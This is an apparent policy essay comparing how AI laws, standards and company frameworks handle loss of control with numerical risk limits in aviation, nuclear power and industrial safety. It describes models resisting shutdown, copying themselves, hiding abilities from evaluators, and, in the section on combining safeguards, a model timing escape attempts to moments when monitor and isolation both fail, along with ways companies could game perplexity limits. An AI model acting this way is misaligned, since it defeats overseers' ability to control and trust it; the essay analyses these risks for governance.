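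The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster above a set threshold. A California Assembly analysis gives that threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The disaster must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

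Evading control therefore does not by itself count as catastrophic under this law. A model that copied itself to a thousand rented servers and then did nothing else would meet the definition only if there was a material risk that it would go on to cause a disaster.

California's reporting rules also cover less severe incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* counts as such incidents a loss of control that causes injury and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The statute covers evasion only if it is deceptive, materially increases catastrophic risk, and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of the incidents that TC260 described in 2026 might be reportable in California, but others probably happened in tests that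 the law exempts.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own capability thresholds, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates international standards, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. A company could cite ISO/IEC 42001 there, but that standard would not give it a threshold for loss of control.

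A company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. So the last two of the four steps can happen in different documents, with the company making a limit measurable in its framework and the law making the framework binding. But the company can loosen the limit, publish the change with its reasons, and comply with the looser version.

### Numbers for harm and numbers for warning

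SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion describe how bad an outcome must be, and nobody can observe whether they have been met until the harm has happened. They therefore can't serve as an early warning, as an upstream gauge does for a town that evacuates when the river reaches four metres.

A developer has to estimate how likely such a disaster is. SB 53 covers "material" risks but doesn't set a minimum probability. One company might consider a one in 10,000 chance material and another might not, even if both agree on what counts as a disaster.

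Legislators can set a harm threshold without solving any scientific problem, since almost everyone agrees that 50 deaths would be terrible. A warning threshold is more useful to a developer deciding whether to continue, but someone has to show that crossing it predicts harm.

This is particularly difficult for loss of control because the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. For example, a model that can copy itself to another server might never try, and a less capable model might try constantly and fail. According to AI Frontiers, the EU Code calls for companies to consider both capabilities and propensities. There is no established way to combine the two into one figure, and a model that recognises a test can hide either.

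Both laws also set computing thresholds that determine which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶. TC260 did not include such a threshold in its 2024 proposal to register powerful systems. These thresholds can go out of date quickly. If a developer learned to train a leading model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, that model would fall outside SB 53's definition, however capable it was.

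### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

A company can adopt a threshold without outside approval. If disagreement between countries were the only obstacle to numerical thresholds, companies would probably have set many of them.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, included capability levels for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). These levels described when a model could reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control. But the company called them "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not use them to decide which risks were acceptable. Version 3.1 has a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, while the "critical" levels in the same chapter are about AI research. Google DeepMind introduced tracked levels on 17 April 2026, according to a later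 addition to its announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Version 3.0 gave no exact figure for the critical levels for AI research either. Google DeepMind set one at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another at a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The second could be tested by giving a model and a team the same work, though Google would have to choose the work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

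The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement. Self-improvement reaches the "critical" level if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a new generation. The lower "high" level has no numerical threshold and applies if a model is as helpful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would be. Self-replication, hiding abilities in tests and undermining safeguards are much closer to loss of control, but OpenAI listed them only as research categories, without thresholds.

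Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output, but the supply of computing power grows no faster than before and progress speeds up by only 40%. The company would have passed the threshold if it refers to researcher productivity, but would be well short of it if it refers to the pace of progress.

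| Company and version | Threshold closest to loss of control | Has a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 and 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness, tracked in 3.1; AI research, critical in both | No exact figure in 3.0's levels for AI research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement; self-replication and undermining safeguards are research categories | Yes, for self-improvement: one-fifth of the 2024 time |
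| Anthropic, 3.0 and 3.1 | AI-accelerated research | Yes: two years of progress in one |

The companies have set numerical thresholds for a possible cause of loss of control, AI that improves AI faster than people can follow, but not for loss of control itself. A company could exceed either threshold while its models still obeyed every command to stop, and a model could escape from a company that was far below both.

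The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since they use different baselines and measure different things, but one is a doubling and the other a fivefold acceleration. A committee agreeing on a single threshold for AI research would have to settle that difference, which the companies never had to do.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that all AI companies could use how well their models predict text as a shared measure. Eight days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human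 abilities improve.

The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower scores.

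Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting to not knowing what these capabilities will be. Pachocki also calls for an industry standard that sets a first limit and a concrete achievement that would allow companies to go beyond it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

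That is unusually close to a measurable limit, but the range is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, and Pachocki does not propose stopping there. Altman and Brockman did not choose a first limit either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

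Davidmanheim objects that the scores depend on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. If one company's system splits the article into 1,300 tokens and the other's splits it into 2,000, the first model has a loss of 1.08 per token, while the second has a loss of 0.70 and appears to have entered Pachocki's range. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so simply comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

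This problem is fairly easy to solve by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could easily make a shared test text. They worry more about cheating. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there, but could still be extremely capable.

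An auditor would notice the missing letter, but a company could more subtly make its model always reserve 10% of the probability for a meaningless token. Every correct token would then get 90% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would score 0.76 and appear to be safely short of the range. If the model always wrote its most likely meaningful token, its answers would not change.

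### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

A limit based on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

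Kaplan also thinks companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, a worry Larsen and colleagues share. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

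Larsen and colleagues agree that the proposal is incomplete but would still adopt it, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think it would provide more time and that companies could add limits on other kinds of progress later. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and could use them all at once when it ended.

The disagreement depends largely on what companies would do when they reached the limit. If they slowed down, even a poor measure would give safety researchers more time, but if they moved their effort to reinforcement learning, the limit could make models more dangerous at the same level of ability. The scores partly support Kaplan's worry, since o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with hardly any change in loss. But the scores don't show that a limit would cause companies to do more reinforcement learning,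 which they already have strong commercial reasons to do.

Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evading monitoring is the closest of these to loss of control. It is also the hardest to score, because a model that is good at evading monitoring may also hide that ability.

These disputes support the idea that measurement is a large part of why TC260 and SC 42 have no limit. OpenAI's leaders wanted a limit and could have set one without a committee's permission, yet they proposed only a unit. Perplexity and the number of ignored shutdown commands are both easy to calculate, but there is no evidence that staying below a particular number keeps people in control. Commercial interest may also contribute, since a company that sets a strict limit first could be the only one to obey it.

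### Whether broad agreement explains the silence

| Document | Who decided, and how | Names the risk | Draws a red line | Makes it measurable | Makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Experts appointed by the Commission, after consultation | Yes | Yes: risk must stay acceptable | Each signatory sets its own tiers | The Code is voluntary; the Act's duties are binding |
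| SB 53, 2025 | Legislature by simple majority, then the governor | Yes | In part: defines a catastrophe but does not ban risky models | A number for harm; developers set warning thresholds | Yes, for reporting and for following one's own framework |
| Company frameworks, 2025–26 | Each company alone | Yes, or behaviour that could lead to it | Yes, in company policy | In part: numbers for AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Only through laws such as SB 53 |
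| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | OpenAI's leaders | Yes | Yes: people must keep control | A unit without a figure | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 needed approval from a supermajority of countries, but none of these documents did. That need for broad agreement may explain why the two standards leave out loss of control. Private authorship cannot explain it, because private companies wrote some of the texts that name loss of control.

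But broadly agreed texts have also named the risk. In November 2023, a month before ISO/IEC published 42001, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which mentions "unintended issues of control". The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed by 523 votes to 46, repeats the phrase in its preamble. SC 42's own TS 8200 needed two-thirds of the votes and also mentions loss of control, so a supermajority requirement does not by itself prevent a standard from naming the risk.

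The two standards that don't name loss of control are general guides for any organisation that uses AI, and SC 42 began work on both before ChatGPT was released. The EU Code, SB 53 and the company frameworks are newer and deal specifically with the most capable models. Their subject and date are at least as good an explanation as their voting rules for why they name loss of control.

These rules are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's rules. If legislators and the Commission's experts took loss of control from the companies' lists of risks, the texts agree partly because they share a source, and it would be wrong to count each one as separate evidence against SC 42's procedure.

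Broad agreement may matter more for numerical warning thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic could each adopt one without persuading the other, and SB 53 and the EU Code leave thresholds to developers, so their drafters didn't have to choose one. But voting can't fully explain the lack of a number, since TC260's frameworks don't have one either.

A European standard could make these causes easier to tell apart. The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such standards and codes as similar practical tools. If JTC 21 writes that standard, national bodies will have to vote on a recent text about the most capable models, and the list they inherit from the Code will already include loss of control. If they removed it, that would be much better evidence that the consensus process was the cause than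 its absence from a management standard that SC 42 began in 2020.

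## Who sets numerical limits for disasters in other industries

Consensus committees have published numerical limits on dangerous failures since the late 1990s, so requiring consensus doesn't rule them out. But most of these limits concern how reliable a safety system has to be, and someone outside the committee decides how much risk of death is acceptable. In aviation and nuclear power, a government regulator usually makes that decision. AI has no equivalent yet. Neither TC260's frameworks nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability of losing control of a model, so a committee writing a test would not know how strict to make it.

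### The scale in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as a sensor and valve that shut off the flow into a chemical tank before the tank bursts. National committees approved it by the same kind of vote as ISO/IEC 42001. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own range of failure rates.

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* describes two sets of bands. For a system that acts only when needed, like the shut-off valve, engineers use the probability that it fails on demand. For a system that works continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

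| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A continuously operating system at the worst rate in the level 4 band would fail dangerously about once in 11,400 years.

To find the right level, engineers work backwards from the risk that the company will tolerate:

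required risk reduction = risk without the safety system ÷ tolerable risk

Suppose that without a shut-off valve, a tank would burst and kill a worker once every 20 years on average, which is a risk of 0.05 a year. The company will tolerate a risk of one in 10,000 a year. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500, so it can fail no more than once in 500 demands. That probability, 0.002, is in the band for level 2. The company can't choose just any level 2 valve, because one that fails once in 150 demands would leave the risk more than three times too high.

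If the company applied the same standard to the same tank but tolerated one death in 1,000 years instead, it would need to reduce the risk by a factor of 50, and a level 1 valve could be enough. If it tolerated only one in 100,000 years, the factor would be 5,000 and the valve would have to reach level 3.

### Who chooses the tolerable risk

IEC 61508 does not set a figure for tolerable risk. It defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society" (quoted in Johnson, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*). An engineer can't calculate that. The board of the company that uses the equipment chooses the figure, according to The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Directors' hymn sheet* (2018), which lists this among the "surprising" facts that directors should know.

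Directors have guidance when choosing a limit. The 61508 Association reports that the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, recommends keeping the risk of death below one in 10,000 a year and treats one in 1,000 as the limit. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the same one-in-1,000 limit for workers and a stricter limit of one in 10,000 for the public. A company that has already given a figure in a safety report under Britain's major-hazard rules should use that figure for its safety levels too.

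IEC 61508 is therefore closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than its tables suggest, since both let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. But a common scale is useful even without a common limit. If Northlake and Southbank, the two hypothetical AI developers, had rated their shutdown systems on the same scale, a customer could see which was more reliable. Opponents of a strict limit also have less reason to vote against a scale, because it doesn't require them to meet any particular level.

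The scale's numbers cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks, but not faults in specifications or software, a gap that matters for AI. Engineers can't meaningfully assign probabilities to such faults, according to the software company itemis. For them, IEC prescribes development methods that become stricter as the level rises. IEC also permits risk analysis without numbers, according to Omron's *Does IEC 61508 Require A Quantitative Risk Analysis To Be Carried Out*, which reproduces IEC's answer to that question.

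### One in a billion for aircraft

In civil aviation, the regulator provides the number. American law requires that any catastrophic failure condition in the systems of a large aircraft be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains what that means. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would have about a 9% chance of experiencing a particular failure of this kind at least once.

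Less severe failures have looser limits. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for conditions that could kill or seriously injure a few people and about 10⁻⁵ for those that significantly reduce the safety margin.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and its origins are surprisingly rough. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

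10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Regulators assumed 100 conditions because adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. Regulators could thus set a limit without a precise theory of accidents, but they needed an accident rate to start from.

Industry bodies develop many of the methods for assessing safety. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes documents on how to carry out a safety assessment, and RTCA, another private body, publishes one on software. The FAA accepts SAE's methods for showing that a design complies, though a manufacturer may propose others. Industry also has some influence on the rules themselves, because an advisory committee's working groups recommended many of the changes behind the 2024 guidance.

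The binding rule uses the words "extremely improbable", while the number is in the guidance, which doesn't have the force of law. Manufacturers can choose not to follow the guidance if they can satisfy the FAA in another way. Aviation has therefore split the last two of the four steps between documents, as California did with SB 53.

The FAA also doesn't rely on the number alone. It doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't help a manufacturer if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA considers it impractical to calculate how often pilots make mistakes. It also accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so manufacturers can instead follow a disciplined development process, which has to be more rigorous where a malfunction would be more severe.

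### Nuclear power before and after it had a number

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for decades without a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A 1954 law called for "adequate protection" of the public but left the regulator to decide what that meant. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for quantifying reactor safety until 1975. Regulators instead made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of defence.

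"Adequate protection" was as vague as Montana's old speed limit, but a reactor operator needed a licence, so the regulator had to decide what was adequate before the reactor started. A general rule about keeping AI under human control would also be more workable if someone had to approve each model before its release.

In 1973, staff at the US nuclear regulator suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Progress was slow until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, after which a presidential commission told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives better. The following year, the NRC's expert advisory committee proposed a set of trial goals. Choosing safety criteria was a "predominantly social and political task", according to the NRC history.

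The advisory committee compared reactors with coal plants, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a large reactor generates in a little over a year. For the same amount of electricity, the committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two. It could estimate the deaths from coal scientifically, but no experiment could show that nuclear power ought to be safer.

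The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, and General Atomic, a reactor company, also proposed numerical goals, but the NRC chose the final ones in 1986. Under one NRC objective, an average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, reactor accidents may add at most one in 2 million. The NRC set the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths, relative to cancer deaths from all other causes.

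Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give two further American figures: less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. The first would allow core damage about once a century across the roughly 95 US reactors. They describe both figures as requirements, which may be too strong, since the NRC issued its safety goals as a policy statement, not a regulation. France's figure for reactor failure is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risks until further reduction would be disproportionately expensive.

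### Does the division of labour hold?

These cases suggest that public authorities decide how much harm is acceptable, while consensus bodies work out how to measure and prevent it. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it.

The division is less clear in the newest American nuclear rules. Under Part 53, a licensing framework that the NRC completed in March 2026, applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) defended this as flexibility and acknowledged that an industry document, NEI 18-04, had informed how the rule classifies accidents by frequency.

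The measures must still be acceptable to the NRC, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In August 2026, the agency published a draft guide to acceptable ways of developing them, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. An AI developer that writes its own threshold under SB 53 doesn't need this kind of approval.

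In Part 53, the NRC also kept its own figure of 25 rem for the radiation dose to people near a plant in accidents the plant is designed to withstand. One commenter wanted 10 rem and pointed out that the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends 2 to 10 rem for the public during an accident. The NRC kept 25 rem for consistency with its other rules and replied that the figure is a design tool, not an acceptable dose. A private expert body can therefore recommend a numerical limit on harm, but a regulator doesn't have to adopt it.

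Food standards are a harder case for the hypothesis. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run by two United Nations agencies, sets international limits on residues in food. Its members are governments, which try to reach consensus. When they couldn't agree on limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, they voted, and the limits passed in 2012 by 69 votes to 67. They would have failed by a wide margin under the ISO/IEC rule that no more than a quarter of votes may be against. Governments still decided what was acceptable, but they did so in an international committee.

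Earthquake engineering is a clearer exception. The American Society of Civil Engineers, a private association, writes a consensus standard called ASCE 7 on the loads that buildings must withstand. Since 2010, its earthquake requirements for most of the United States have aimed at a 1% probability that an ordinary building collapses within 50 years, or about one in 5,000 a year. A consensus committee chose this probability as acceptable, and state and local governments make the standard binding by adopting it in their building codes.

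So public authorities commonly set the numerical limits, but consensus bodies can do it too, which weakens the idea that SC 42's procedure rules out a catastrophic limit. By the standards of aviation and nuclear power, it is fairly normal that an international committee has not decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. The lack of a figure in TC260's frameworks is more surprising, because the CAC is the kind of public authority that sets such figures in other industries.

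The nuclear history partly excuses the CAC. The United States took 32 years to get from the 1954 law to the 1986 safety goals, and TC260 published its first framework only two years ago.

### What AI lacks

The British regulators who certified Concorde could start from a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours because many aircraft had already crashed. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control. The incidents that TC260 described in 2026 show that models sometimes resist shutdown, but calculating a rate would also require counting the times models shut down when instructed.

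Engineers in older industries also agree on what can go wrong. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of sudden changes in wind. Its software may be complicated, but the system can fail in only three ways that matter: it can give a false alarm, mislead the crew or stop predicting. Nobody can write such a short list for a general-purpose AI model. Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid technological change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

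Aviation and nuclear power also have regulators that decide whether a company's evidence is good enough. Behrens and Özcan describe AI companies as mainly governing themselves. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have since added binding duties, but neither law sets a maximum probability of loss of control for a regulator to enforce.

The hardest difference to remove between AI models and mechanical parts is that a model could cause a failure deliberately. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that manufacturers consider in these assessments, and a model hiding its abilities from evaluators is more like sabotage than like a part wearing out.

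### The case for using these methods anyway

Some researchers think the methods can be adapted to AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite two proposals from 2025 that draw on nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a systematic way to identify and analyse AI risks, and Campos and colleagues propose a complete framework for managing them.

The 1975 study that introduced quantitative methods for American reactors came out four years before Three Mile Island. Its engineers had no series of meltdowns to count, so they broke a severe accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by the failure of a pump, and combined the probabilities of the steps to estimate how likely the whole accident was.

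The same can be done for AI, at least on paper. Suppose that a model tries to escape in one task out of 1,000, a monitor misses one attempt in 100, and the isolation around the model fails one time in 1,000. If these events are independent, the probability of an escape is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per task

A company that ran 100 million tasks a year would expect one escape a year.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption of independence. The monitor and the isolation are both down in one task out of 100,000. If the model could tell when that happened and always tried to escape then, the probability of escape would rise to 10⁻⁵ per task, and the company should expect 1,000 escapes a year. The model might still make an attempt in only one task out of 1,000 overall, so its average behaviour would look no worse.

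Testing is easier for AI than for aircraft in some ways. An evaluator needs about 3 ÷ *p* trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below *p*. Showing that a model ignores fewer than one stop command in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials, which a computer can run automatically. Showing that an aircraft system fails less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour would take about 3 billion hours of testing. However, the AI trials would be very weak evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested.

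Methods that don't depend on probabilities may be easier to transfer to AI. For example, the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and it counts several failures as one unless engineers can show that they are independent. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not count a monitor and an isolated test environment as two safeguards if the same model might get past both.

The FAA also gave up on calculating probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment, because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could similarly forbid developers to give a model permission to change the system that shuts it down. This limit would be measurable, because an inspector could check it by reading a list of permissions, without estimating how often models disobey. The rule would not stop a model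 that found a security flaw and used it to gain the permission itself, which is roughly what TC260 says some models have done.

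## Whether China's declarations have led to measurable standards

TC260's frameworks have led the committee to publish, since January 2025, a plan for AI safety standards, guides to emergency response and the safe use of AI, a draft national standard on grading risks, and a long report on AI agents. Several of these texts repeat the demand for human control, but apparently none contains a test that a developer would fail by losing control of a model. TC260 has set measurable requirements on other subjects, such as exact pass marks for chatbots' answers and a minimum size for the label on an AI-generated picture.

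### What a declaration can do without a number

A declaration can be useful even if nobody can measure compliance with it. A standards committee can use it to decide what to work on next, and it can give an agency a mandate to hire staff and call meetings. Researchers can cite it when they ask for money to build tests. Developers may take it as an early warning of regulation, and diplomats can use its wording in talks with other governments.

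It doesn't specify when to act, and a regulator can't use it to show that a developer has exceeded a limit. If a model kept running after a few stop commands, its developer could respond that staff regained control every time.

According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the central government emergency legal authority to suspend work on AI that could threaten human survival. Zhou wants strict criteria to prevent abuse of this power. "Loss of control" would be too vague a criterion by itself.

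### A plan and an emergency guide

Framework 1.0 most clearly affected TC260's own agenda. In early 2025, the committee asked for comments on a draft plan that matched existing and future standards to the risks in the framework. According to SESEC, it had by then published 16 documents on AI security, including 12 recommended national standards, and was working on eight more. Only one of the eight was to be mandatory, almost certainly the standard on labelling AI-generated content, which came out a few weeks later.

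The plan covers seven kinds of risk, and loss of control isn't one of them. Loss of control presumably comes under ethics, as it does in Framework 1.0, so a drafter could write ethics standards on bias and fairness without addressing AI that copies itself.

The emergency-response guide is stronger evidence that TC260 didn't carry the warning over into its practical documents. TC260 published the guide on 22 September 2025, a week after making the prevention of loss of control a governing principle. AI Safety in China found that the guide doesn't mention loss of control and mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly.

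The guide covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. It sorts incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is an example of a top-level incident. If a model copied itself to a few rented servers and did nothing else, no service would fail and no customer would lose money, so the incident might fall in the lowest level or none.

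TC260 had issued a first draft in December 2024 and took its incident categories from a 2023 standard on cybersecurity incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That may explain the omission, though nine months was enough time to correct it. The guide still has some value for loss of control, because companies that follow it will have a response team, regular drills and a way to alert regulators.

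### Human control in the January 2026 guide

TC260 went further in its draft guide to the safe use of AI. The last of the guide's six principles is that humans must have final control over AI. To support this principle, TC260 recommended one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. For AI that physically interacts with people, it called for a shutdown method that a person can easily operate, so that a machine that goes out of control can still be stopped.

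TC260 included no test of whether the shutdown works on a system that resists it, so a robot arm could do well on all the tests in the guide and still ignore a stop command. The tests depend on what the AI does. If it controls a physical device, testers should check that it avoids unplanned collisions and doesn't shake violently or keep freezing. If it makes important decisions, they should look for backdoors and check whether interference with its inputs changes the result.

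Even these tests have no common pass mark. An organisation compares the results with the level of safety it planned, then adjusts the model if the gap is small and redesigns it if the gap is large. This is much like the approach of ISO/IEC 42001, which TC260 lists in the guide's bibliography. The type of document seems to matter, because TC260 also lets organisations set their own targets when it writes general guidance for every industry.

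The guide recommends that each organisation that builds or runs an AI application assess its own safety capabilities, and that the resulting maturity level be no lower than the application's risk level. An organisation that falls short has to improve or let another take over. If companies follow this recommendation, the five risk levels will help determine who can build or run an application, so a lot will depend on how assessors assign them.

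### Grading an agent under the draft standard

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing, a news service from the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, an assessor first classifies the application by its setting (such as finance or health care), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and its capability and autonomy. The assessor then considers how likely and how severe the risks are, and assigns one of the five levels used in Framework 2.0. If more than one level applies, the application gets the highest.

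In this account, the task has replaced scale as the framework's third factor. That is a small improvement for addressing loss of control, because an agent with few users can still control something dangerous. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. In China Briefing's reading, the list mirrors the risk categories of Framework 2.0, so it probably includes loss of control.

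China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* both give 13 September 2027 as the end of the comment period. China Briefing takes the 14-month period as a sign that TC260 expects substantial input from industry. The year could also be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, the normal minimum comment period for a recommended standard.

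The grading might work as follows for a hypothetical agent that runs the waterworks of a city of 300,000 people. The agent controls the pumps and the chlorine dose, orders chemicals and writes its own scripts. Two assessors agree about the setting, the task, the agent's abilities and four of the five domains, but disagree about the chance that the agent will block an emergency stop.

Assessor A puts that chance at one in a million per year and Assessor B at one in 1,000. Both think a blocked stop could expose the whole city to unsafe water. The expected number of people exposed is therefore 0.3 a year for A and 300 a year for B. They place this risk under cognition and derivative risks:

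| Domain | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | Moderate | Moderate |
| Information | Low | Low |
| Physical world | Considerable | Considerable |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Moderate | Major |
| Ethics | Low | Low |
| **Overall, if the highest level prevails** | **Considerable** | **Major** |

A points to a trial in which the agent obeyed all 2,000 stop commands. B replies that TC260 itself has reported models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Even if the agent did not detect the trial, 2,000 successes rule out only failure rates above about one in 670, at 95% confidence. If the waterworks needs one emergency stop a year, the result is consistent with both estimates.

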